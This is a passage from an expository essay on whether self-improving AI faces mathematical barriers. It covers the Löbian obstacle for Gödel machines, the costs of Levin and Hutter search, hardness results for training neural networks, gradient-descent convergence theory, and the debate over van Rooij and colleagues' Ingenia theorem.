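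Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle, because Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine itself cannot prove. The machine can still justify some rewrites. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, while the original software would first spend a long time on unrewarded preparation. A rewrite that only presses the lever proves nothing, so the machine can justify it without showing that any future proofs can be trusted. The obstacle affects rewrites that keep the proof searcher, and repeated self-improvement needs those rewrites.

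### Probabilities instead of proofs

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a partial repair by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. Tarski proved in the 1930s that an expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then state a version of "this sentence is false". Christiano and his co-authors show that such a language can nevertheless contain a function $P$ for the probabilities that a system assigns to its sentences. The system can also describe these probabilities correctly, in the sense that

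$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

A sentence G reads "the probability of G is below 50%", and the system assigns it a probability of exactly 50%. The system is certain that this probability lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, or within any narrower range around 50%. It avoids a contradiction because it remains uncertain whether the value is slightly below 50%.

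The original proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to compute them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a different method that a computer can run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines them over time.

Fallenstein and Soares report that the system of Christiano and his co-authors still runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The Alignment Forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* points out that such a system can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, but cannot give any positive probability to the combined claim that they are coherent and that the principle above holds as a statement within the system.

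*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It sketches proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility would have no reason to prefer modifying themselves. One of the proofs assumes that the agent's separate choices never work against each other, an assumption the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable". The results also concern an agent leaving itself unchanged, whereas self-improvement requires it to recognise a better successor.

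Using probabilities also weakens the guarantee. If a gate accepts changes that are each 99.9% likely to be improvements, about one in a thousand will not be.

### Levin's and Hutter's guaranteed searches

Even where a proof exists, the machine has to find it. Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, shows what a guarantee of success can cost. It applies to problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding the factors of a large number. The method runs every possible program in parallel, giving a program of $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of the computing time, and checks each answer that comes out. If some program of $l$ bits solves the problem, the search will succeed within about

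$$2^{l} \times (\text{that program's running time} + \text{the time to check its answer}).$$

Nobody has to know the program in advance, and for a fixed program the slowdown is the same however large the problem gets. But if the program is 100 bits long, about 12 characters of ordinary text, the slowdown can reach $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$. A task that this program could finish in a microsecond, including the check, could take the search 40 million billion years, and each extra bit in the program doubles that time.

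Levin search also requires a quick way to check each candidate, which AI design often lacks. Schmidhuber points out that if the goal is to maximize reward over a whole lifetime, testing one candidate would use up that lifetime.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces the check with proofs. His algorithm starts from a program or formal specification that defines the right answer, and it looks for a faster program that provably gives the same answers. It divides the computing time among three processes:

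- 10% goes to listing all proofs and picking out those which show that some program is correct and runs within a stated time limit;
- 10% goes to calculating these limits for the input at hand;
- 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes.

For any program $p$ with a provable time limit $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, the total time is at most

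$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \times (\text{time to calculate } t_p(x)) + c_p.$$

On large enough inputs, the algorithm is therefore usually about five times slower than the fastest program with a suitable proof. For example, nobody knows whether a program can multiply two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^2 \log n$ steps. If one exists and has such a proof, Hutter's algorithm can already do the same job in about five times as many steps, plus a fixed number of extra steps.

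The constants make this useless in practice. If $p$ has 100 bits, $d_p$ is at least $40 \times 2^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{31}$. The fixed term $c_p$ grows exponentially with the length of the proof, because the algorithm goes through all shorter proofs first. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, $c_p$ exceeds $10^{302}$ steps.

Hutter's algorithm also has a problem related to the Löbian obstacle. The algorithm always gives the right answers, but its own proof system cannot prove this, because such a proof would establish the system's consistency.

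Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine partly to escape these constants by letting it rewrite its own proof searcher. But the machine has to find its first useful proof with the original searcher, which is a version of Levin search. If the shortest program that writes this proof has 30 instructions, each chosen from 10 possibilities, the search could take about $10^{30}$ times as long as running that program.

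### Why working systems use tests

This computation time comes from searching blindly. Hutter suggests that more elaborate theorem provers could reduce his constants. Better provers would also make it more practical to require a proof before accepting well-defined changes, such as replacing a subroutine with a faster one that gives the same answers.

They would help much less with a claim such as "this new chatbot is more useful". Proving that would require axioms about what people will ask and which answers will help them, and nobody knows how to write these down. Good's argument doesn't require such proofs, however. His machine has to find better designs, which it can do without a guarantee that it will always succeed or that every change it accepts is an improvement.

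Zhang and colleagues found in their review that practical self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine despite its name, rely on benchmarks and statistical estimates, without the guarantee of a proof. Schmidhuber's own earlier systems also learned from results. Their success-story algorithm let a program modify itself and later undid any changes that were not followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

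## The NP-hardness of training and the success of gradient descent

Training a neural network is also a way of improving a program by testing it. The training software measures the network's error on a set of examples, changes the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Since the late 1980s, theorists have proved that finding the weights that minimize this error is NP-hard, even for tiny networks. Over the same period, engineers went from training networks with thousands of weights to hundreds of billions.

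### The training problem and Judd's theorem

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A ReLU unit, for example, replaces a negative total with 0. Units between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden units.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, state the training problem as a yes-or-no question. Someone supplies an architecture, a list of $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and desired outputs $y_i$, a cost function $c$ that measures how far an output is from the desired one, and a threshold $\delta$. Do weights and biases $w$ exist such that

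$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big) \le \delta\,?$$

Here $f_w$ is the function that the network computes with those weights and biases. If $\delta$ is 0, the network must reproduce every example exactly. Finding suitable weights is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because a method that always found them when they exist would fail only when there are none.

In 1987, Stephen Judd studied the exact version, which he called the loading problem: deciding whether a given network can memorise a given set of examples. He proved that it is NP-complete. Honavar (1992) explains in *Book Review* that Judd showed how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network and a set of examples. The problem remains NP-complete even if the network has only two layers and each unit has at most three inputs, if there are at most three examples, or if the network must get only 67% of the examples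 right. Judd concluded in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning* that learning in networks has no efficient general solution.

However, his networks had irregular connections, and the number of hidden units grew with the number of inputs, so small, regular networks might still have been easy to train.

### Three units are enough

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) shows that even a very small network can be hard to train. The network has $n$ inputs, each 0 or 1, which feed two hidden units, which feed one output unit. All three are threshold units, which switch on if their weighted total exceeds some threshold and stay off otherwise. Given a set of examples labelled positive or negative, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make the output unit switch on for exactly the positive examples.

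The proof starts from set splitting, an NP-complete problem about dividing items between two teams. Given some groups of items, can one divide the items so that no group ends up entirely in one team? (A recent survey, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, names a different starting problem, 3-dimensional matching, but the original proof uses set splitting.)

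Take three items, a, b and c, and two groups, {a, b} and {b, c}. Blum and Rivest translate them into training examples with one input per item:

- the input 000 is positive;
- each single item (100, 010 and 001) is negative;
- each group (110 and 011) is positive.

Putting a and c in one team and b in the other splits both groups. This division sets the weights of the two hidden units, one for each team. Each unit has a weight of −1 on its own team's items and 3 on the others, and it switches on if the weighted total is above −½.

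| Input | Desired | Unit 1: −a + 3b − c | Unit 2: 3a − b + 3c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | positive | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | negative | −1 | 3 |
| 010 | negative | 3 | −1 |
| 001 | negative | −1 | 3 |
| 110 | positive | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | positive | 2 | 2 |

Both units are on for exactly the positive examples, so the output unit only has to check that both are on.

The translation also works in reverse. Suppose some weights fit all the examples in this way. Each single item is a negative example, so at least one hidden unit is off for it, and we can assign the item to that unit's team. Now suppose a whole group were in unit 1's team. Unit 1 is on for 000, so each item in the group must lower its total by enough to switch it off. Together the items lower the total further, so unit 1 would also be off for the group. But the group is a positive example, so both units must be on for it, which is a contradiction.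 The same argument applies to unit 2, so every group is split between the two teams.

Six further examples on three extra inputs prevent the output unit from separating the examples in any other way. A fast method for training this network would therefore solve set splitting, and with it every problem in NP. With the groups {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, no division works because two of the three items must share a team, so no weights fit the corresponding examples.

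Threshold units are rare today, but the result does not depend on them. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) extended it to three units with a continuous activation function. They also observed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed.

### Problems harder than NP

The weights are the natural evidence to check in a proof that training is in NP, but they are real numbers, and writing them exactly may take infinitely many digits.

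Abrahamsen and colleagues showed that the general training problem is complete for a class called ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. The standard problem in this class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. 3-SAT can be written as such a system, because the equation $x(1-x)=0$ forces $x$ to be 0 or 1, and the clause "x or y or not z" becomes $x + y + (1 - z) \ge 1$. So ∃ℝ contains NP. It lies inside PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP.

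Even small problems in this class can be hard. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square. When they wrote, people knew only that its side is between 3.788 and 3.878.

Their proof relies on networks with specially chosen connections. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, point out that those examples would be easy to fit if every unit were connected to every unit in the next layer. They then prove completeness for such fully connected networks too, with just two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and two outputs. The proof encodes equations of two kinds, $X+Y=Z$ and $X \cdot Y=1$:

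1. Some data points fix the network's function almost completely, leaving only the slopes of certain strips free. Each slope represents a variable.
2. Where strips cross, another data point forces their slopes to satisfy an addition.
3. The two outputs share the same hidden units. With few units available, this links a slope in one output to a slope in the other so that their product is 1.

These two kinds of equation can force irrational solutions. If $Y+Y=X$ and $X \cdot Y=1$, then $2Y^2=1$, so $Y$ is $1/\sqrt2$ or $-1/\sqrt2$. Bertschinger and colleagues show that, as a result, some sets of whole-number data can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. If the network has one output instead of two, the training problem is in NP.

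Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that this explains why people train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error, rather than with the powerful solvers available for NP-complete problems. That explanation is doubtful because it depends on exact arithmetic. As they acknowledge, real networks use 32-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and developers do not need the exact optimum.

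Limiting the precision doesn't make every case easy, though. In *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, Doron-Arad (2024) shows that training is NP-hard even with a single example when each weight must come from a given finite list. Suppose the input is 1, the desired output is 1,000, and the network adds up its weights. If the first weight may be 0 or 137, the second 0 or 286, and so on, fitting the example means choosing numbers from a list that add up to 1,000. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

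For deep networks, Doron-Arad shows under two unproved assumptions that the problem is not in NP, even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The proof uses units that multiply and divide, so the numbers inside the network can grow extremely fast. For example, squaring 2 fifty times gives a number with about $10^{15}$ binary digits. Doron-Arad notes that numbers in practical networks do not usually grow like this, and that engineers, not an adversary, choose the permitted values when they round weights.

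### Two inputs are enough

One might hope that training becomes easy when each example contains very little information. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, show that it doesn't. Training a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output to zero error is NP-hard. (DasGupta and colleagues' fast method is for networks with a fixed number of units, whereas here the hidden layer can grow.)

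The proof uses a shape that Froese and Hertrich call a levee, a straight ridge across the plane of possible inputs. If $t$ is the distance from its centre line, scaled suitably, four ReLU units produce the ridge:

$$[t+2]_+ - [t+1]_+ - [t-1]_+ + [t-2]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 near the centre line and falls to 0 on both sides. Data points leave each levee a choice between a few directions, and these choices encode which variables in a logical formula are true.

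The best known exact method for this kind of network takes about $2^k n^{dk}$ steps for $k$ hidden units, $d$ inputs and $n$ examples. With 10 hidden units, two inputs and 1,000 examples, it takes about $10^{63}$ steps. Froese and Hertrich also give more precise lower bounds on the running time, but these assume the exponential-time hypothesis, which the NP-hardness proof does not require.

There are also positive results. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for training ReLU networks of any fixed size in which each hidden unit has at most one outgoing connection. It also shows how to convert every other fixed-size ReLU architecture into one that the method can train. The new architecture has the same depth and can compute everything the original could. The conversion only has to copy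 units, so that a unit with three outgoing connections becomes three units with one each. It is still unknown whether the *original* architecture can be trained in polynomial time. The power of $n$ in the running time also grows with the size of the network, so the method is of no use for large networks.

### From the theorems to "training is intractable"

An argument against self-improving AI could use these theorems as follows:

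1. To build a better AI, a developer must find weights that make some network fit its training data.
2. Deciding whether such weights exist is NP-hard.
3. So, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can do it for every architecture and every set of examples.
4. Training is therefore intractable.

The third step is correct, but the fourth does not follow from it. The problem in the theorems differs from the one developers face in three ways: the architecture is fixed in advance, the examples can encode a puzzle, and the error must fall below a given threshold.

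Developers can change a network's architecture if training goes badly. Blum and Rivest noted that a problem that is hard for one network might be easy for another, or with the inputs encoded differently. In their example, the output unit switches on when exactly one of the two hidden units is on. Training this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. Each hidden unit checks whether a linear expression is positive, so the two units disagree when the product of their expressions is negative. That product expands to a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A single threshold unit that receives the inputs and these pairwise products can therefore compute the same function. With 100 inputs it needs about 5,000 weights, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds them in polynomial time.

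Honavar made the same objection to Judd's result. If the architecture may change, memorising the examples is trivial, because a large enough network can store them in a look-up table. As Judd had pointed out, such a table would not generalise to new inputs.

Blum and Rivest's examples encode a set-splitting puzzle. Honavar observes that real-world data have regularities that such puzzles lack. For instance, similar images usually need similar labels. This is a good reason to doubt that worst cases are typical, but it does not prove that natural data are easy. Bertschinger and colleagues' hard examples look quite simple, with only 13 different labels and a solution that never changes steeply between neighbouring inputs.

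Engineers could escape the NP-hardness of chip layout by accepting a slightly longer wire, but accepting an approximate solution helps less in training. Froese and Hertrich point out that if the lowest possible error is 0, a method that guarantees an error at most 100 times the lowest must also reach exactly 0. Judd's hardness result holds even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right.

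Even finding an improvement is NP-hard in the worst case. Suppose a fast method could take any weights for Blum and Rivest's network and, whenever possible, return weights that classify more examples correctly. With 1,000 examples, repeating this at most 1,000 times would produce the best possible weights and so settle the NP-hard question of whether a perfect fit exists. Defenders of the objection can use this argument to answer the complaint that self-improvement requires only a better design, not the best one. But not every round has to be hard, and perhaps only the last one is. A developer who starts from random weights may be able to improve them a lot before reaching a hard round.

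### Adding hidden units

The most important escape is to use a larger network than the task requires. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, call this over-specification. They show that, if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, a perfect fit is generally easy to find:

1. Choose all the weights before the last layer at random and leave them fixed.
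2. Calculate what each hidden unit outputs for each example.
3. Choose the last layer's weights so that the weighted sums of these outputs match the desired outputs.

The last step is easy because the output depends linearly on the remaining weights. Fitting the examples exactly only requires solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per example and at least as many unknowns. More generally, the error is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of these weights, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point.

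The XOR function is a small example. It is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar show that no single threshold unit can compute it. A unit that did would need a bias $b<0$ to be off for the input (0, 0), and weights with $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$ to be on for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the last two conditions gives $w_1+w_2+b>-b>0$, so the unit would also be on for (1, 1), where it should be off.

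Now take four hidden ReLU units, one for each of the four examples, with arbitrary weights:

$$h_1=[2x_1+x_2-1]_+,\quad h_2=[x_1-2x_2+1]_+,\quad h_3=[3x_2-x_1]_+,\quad h_4=[x_1+x_2+1]_+.$$

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

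The last layer needs weights $v_1$ to $v_4$ such that $v_1h_1+v_2h_2+v_3h_3+v_4h_4$ equals the desired output in every row. The first row gives $v_2=-v_4$, and the second then gives $v_1=1$. The other two rows become $3v_3+2v_4=1$ and $2v_3+3v_4=-2$, so $v_3=1.4$ and $v_4=-1.6$, which makes $v_2=1.6$. With these weights, the network computes XOR exactly. The same four hidden units would work for any desired outputs, because the four equations always have a solution.

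This does not contradict Blum and Rivest or provide a fast method for set splitting. A hidden layer with one unit per example can fit their training examples whether or not the groups can be split, so a successful fit no longer shows whether they can. This is why Froese and Hertrich assume fewer hidden units than examples.

However, the method is a poor way to build AI. Solving $n$ equations in the standard way takes about $n^3$ steps, which is quick for 1,000 examples but impractical for a trillion. Livni and colleagues also warn that networks this large "will overfit in any reasonable scenario", meaning they will match the training examples but do badly on new ones. Even so, the result shows that the difficulty of training depends on how tightly the network's size constrains training. Livni and colleagues also found in experiments that larger networks are easier to train.

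### Gradient descent in very wide networks

In practice, people don't freeze the early layers. They train all the weights together by gradient descent, and the error is then no longer a convex function of the weights. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets out what general theory guarantees in this case. If the error $E$ is a smooth function of the weights and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, each step from weights $w_k$ to $w_{k+1}$ satisfies

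$$E(w_{k+1}) \le E(w_k) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \nabla E(w_k)\rVert^2,$$

where the gradient $\nabla E$ lists how steeply the error changes with each weight. The error cannot fall below 0, so the gradients must shrink towards 0. Training therefore approaches flat ground. But flat ground may be the bottom of a shallow valley far above the lowest point, or a saddle, which curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states plainly that there is no general reason for such a method to find the lowest point.

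Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent can train one kind of over-parameterised network, meaning a network with many more weights than it needs to fit the training data. Their network is very wide, with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random starting weights. If no two inputs point in the same or opposite directions, gradient descent reduces the training error towards 0 with high probability, multiplying it by a factor below 1 at every step.

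Their proof follows the network's predictions instead of its weights. Let $u_i$ be the prediction for example $i$ and $y_i$ the desired output. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the predictions change at the rate

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \sum_j H_{ij}\,(y_j - u_j).$$

The number $H_{ij}$ measures how much correcting example $j$ also moves the prediction for example $i$. Suppose there are two examples, with $H_{11}=H_{22}=1$ and $H_{12}=H_{21}=0.5$. If both predictions are too low by the same amount, each correction helps the other, and the errors shrink at a rate of 1.5. If one prediction is too low and the other too high by the same amount, the corrections partly cancel, but the errors still shrink at a rate of 0.5. Training could get stuck only if the corrections for some combination of errors cancelled completely. This happens if the two inputs are identical and all four numbers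 are 1, since no network can give two different answers to the same input.

These numbers could change during training, and a harmless combination might become a harmful one. A wide enough network prevents this, because with thousands of hidden units, each has to move only a little to correct an error. Du and colleagues show that, with $m$ hidden units, the distance each one moves shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. $H$ therefore stays close to its starting value, and the errors keep shrinking.

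The required width is on the order of $n^6$ for $n$ examples, and more if some inputs are nearly parallel. For 1,000 examples this means about $10^{18}$ hidden units, whereas Livni and colleagues' method needs 1,000. Du and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 examples necessarily used far smaller networks, and gradient descent still worked.

Later proofs reduced the gap. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, called the earlier widths unrealistic. They proved that for smooth activation functions and typical data, about $n^2$ weights in total are enough, or a million for 1,000 examples. In their experiments, a small multiple of $n$ was enough. Jakhmola (2025), in *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures*, compares guarantees for various architectures and assumptions, with requirements ranging from about $n^{14}$ hidden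 units down to about $n$.

However, a smaller width does not remove the main weakness of Du and colleagues' explanation. If the hidden units' weights hardly change during training, the units compute almost the same features afterward as they did at their random initialization. The network then behaves much like Livni and colleagues' network with its frozen early layers. Practical networks can change these features substantially as they train, and this seems to be a large part of why they are useful.

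### Why large networks train reliably

Another line of work allows the hidden units to move. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend it to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and to a single attention layer, which language models use to relate words to one another. They consider a layer with infinitely many units (or attention heads), whose starting weights cover every possible setting. Whenever the network's error could be lower, some kinds of unit would reduce it. The starting weights cover every setting, so some units are already close to the useful kind. Training makes their contribution grow, which prevents the network from settling at weights that are not optimal.

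The result shows that if training converges, it reaches the lowest possible error, but it does not show that training converges or how long that takes. It also assumes one layer of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Petit and colleagues write that a general theory for finite networks "remains elusive".

Such a theory would need to make some assumptions, because gradient descent does fail on some finite networks. Petit and colleagues cite earlier work showing that small ReLU networks can have valleys that trap it, even when the data come from a network of the same kind. Depth can also make it extremely slow. In a chain of 50 units that each multiply the signal by one weight, the effect of changing any weight is proportional to the product of the other 49. If each of those is 0.5, the product is about $2\times10^{-15}$, and training barely moves. If every weight starts at 1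 instead, the product is 1, and training at least begins without this problem. Engineers have learned to choose starting weights and architectures that avoid such failures. People kept the networks now in use partly because they train well, so these networks are not a random sample of all possible ones.

A popular informal explanation is that valleys become rare as the number of weights grows. A flat point is a valley only if the error curves upwards in every direction. If each of 1,000 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance of this would be $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. Nearly all flat points would then be saddles, which gradient descent usually escapes. The directions in a real network are not independent, so the calculation is only suggestive. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the rarity of bad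 valleys as something researchers believe rather than know.

Even the basic guarantee that each step lowers the error often doesn't apply in practice, because it requires small steps. In a valley with curvature $S$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta S$ at each step. If $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, for example, the limit is a curvature of 20. During training, the curvature often rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near it without training failing, a state researchers call the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) reports that existing optimisation theory could not explain this behaviour, and calls the dynamics of training "poorly understood" even in simple settings.

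Researchers have since learned to describe it better. When the curvature becomes too high, the weights start to bounce between the sides of the valley, which pushes them towards a less steep part of it. *Edge Flow* (2026) models this process with equations that closely follow the course of training in several kinds of network, including how the curvature overshoots its limit and then settles. The match is not perfect, and predicting the course of training does not prove that it will reach a low error.

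It is also unclear how much the theorems about over-parameterised networks apply to today's language models. Developers usually train these models on far more words than the models have weights, so the models cannot memorise everything and their error never reaches 0. The ease of finding a perfect fit therefore cannot explain why training still lowers their error reliably. No known theorem explains which features of real text and images make this possible.

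The convergence theorems also do not show that a trained network will work on new data, which is what the developer ultimately wants. Du and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which researchers replaced the correct labels in a dataset with random ones, and gradient descent still brought the training error to 0. Their theorem covers this case too, because it does not assume that the labels are correct. A network that has memorised random labels has solved an NP-hard kind of problem, but it is useless for labelling anything new.

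## Whether human-level ability can be learned from data

A network that fits its training data may still fail on inputs it has never seen, and some critics think AI faces a mathematical limit here. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a proof, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, that producing human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. The NP-hardness results about training assume a particular network, whereas this theorem covers every learning method, including those not yet invented. Training on human data is the most obvious way to build a machine that designs AI as well as people do, so a sound proof would be a serious problem for Good's argument.

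### The AI-by-Learning problem

The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can repeatedly draw error-free samples of human behaviour from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each sample pairs a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ bits, with something a person might do in it. Out of the set $B$ of all possible behaviours, a smaller set $B_s$ is human-like in situation $s$. Ingenia has room for a program of at most $K$ bits and must find a program $A$ of that size such that

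$$\Pr\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, so $A$ only has to beat guessing by $\epsilon(n)$. Ingenia only has to find such an $A$ with probability at least $\delta(n)$. Both quantities may be small, but for large $n$ they must be at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Suppose that situations are 1,000 bits long, that 10 of the 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation are human-like, and that $d$ is 1. Guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so Ingenia has to find a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time, and it only has to find one in 1 out of 1,000 attempts.

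Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, that a suitable program exists, and that it runs in polynomial time. Any difficulty must therefore lie in finding the program. They regard the difficulty of Ingenia's problem as a lower bound on that of the real one, because real engineers have messier data and higher ambitions.

### The proof

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver can draw pairs of an $n$-bit string $x$ and a single bit $y$, and knows that one of two cases holds:

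- Some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$.
- No program of at most $k$ bits, however slow, is right with a probability above $1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-\gamma}}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With $\gamma = 1/2$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the advantage over guessing in the second case is at most $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. Although the two cases differ greatly, no fast method can always tell which one holds unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised method.

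Now suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string $x$ as a situation and the matching bit $y$ as the human-like behaviour, and set $K = k$.
2. Run M on samples, which gives a program $A$.
3. Test $A$ on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
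5. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise answer that the second does.

In the first case a good program exists, so each run of M has some chance of finding one that beats guessing. If that chance is 1 in 100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is below 1 in 20,000. If the program is right 51% of the time, a million fresh samples are easily enough to distinguish it from a coin flip. In the second case, no program of the permitted size can pass the test. The procedure is therefore fast and almost always right. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

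Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because anyone who could quickly model the pieces and join them would have a fast method for modeling the whole mind.

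### One distribution or all of them

The first step of the proof gives M strings that may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. A method could learn very well from human behaviour and still return nothing useful for arbitrary strings, in which case the proof doesn't reach a contradiction.

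The proof works only if M can learn from every distribution that some program can sample in polynomial time. The appendix to the original paper requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some such distribution. Guerzhoy points out that researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed functions cannot be learned. To reach a conclusion about AI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that every fast method fails on the distribution of human behaviour in particular.

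Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and natural images have a hierarchical structure. Guerzhoy compares ignoring such structure to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete in general. The formula might have only two variables in each clause, which would make it easy to solve.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would make learnable tasks intractable. If "human behaviour" is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, every step of the proof stays the same, and the conclusion is that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network to do it in 2012. A defender could reply that they somehow succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy adds an example that is obviously easy. By the same proof,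 it would be intractable to learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

For the same reason, the theorem does not give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. Perfect data and a low standard make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but the need to handle every distribution may make it much harder.

No theorem of this form could hold for one fixed distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program with human-like behaviour exists. A "learning method" that ignores its data and prints that program would be fast and would solve the problem for that distribution. Nobody knows how to write this method, but the theorem is supposed to rule out unknown methods too. A proof of intractability therefore needs a family of possible distributions, so that the learner has to use the data to find out which one the data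 came from. The relevant family would be all the ways people might behave, given what engineers already know about them, which is much narrower than all the distributions a program can sample.

### The authors' later statements

Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem concerns only distributions that can be sampled in polynomial time. Guerzhoy replies that these still include plenty of data that no person would produce, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse.

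*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest, treats the theorem as established and does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning. In a footnote in the preprint, they accept that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and deny only that such systems can do so across all domains. This would allow for ImageNet, but the proof does not distinguish between narrow tasks and all domains. Its strings can encode photographs or the whole of human life, and its conclusion applies equally to both.

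The 2024 paper describes training AI systems to human-level cognition as possible in principle but infeasible in practice. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij goes further and says that training can never achieve this.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks a better proof is conceivable but would face several barriers. One is defining "human-like" precisely. To show that learning human behaviour is hard, a proof must translate a known hard problem into the specific distribution of human behaviour, which nobody has described mathematically. A defender might say that human behaviour is close enough to arbitrary, but that claim would also need a proof.

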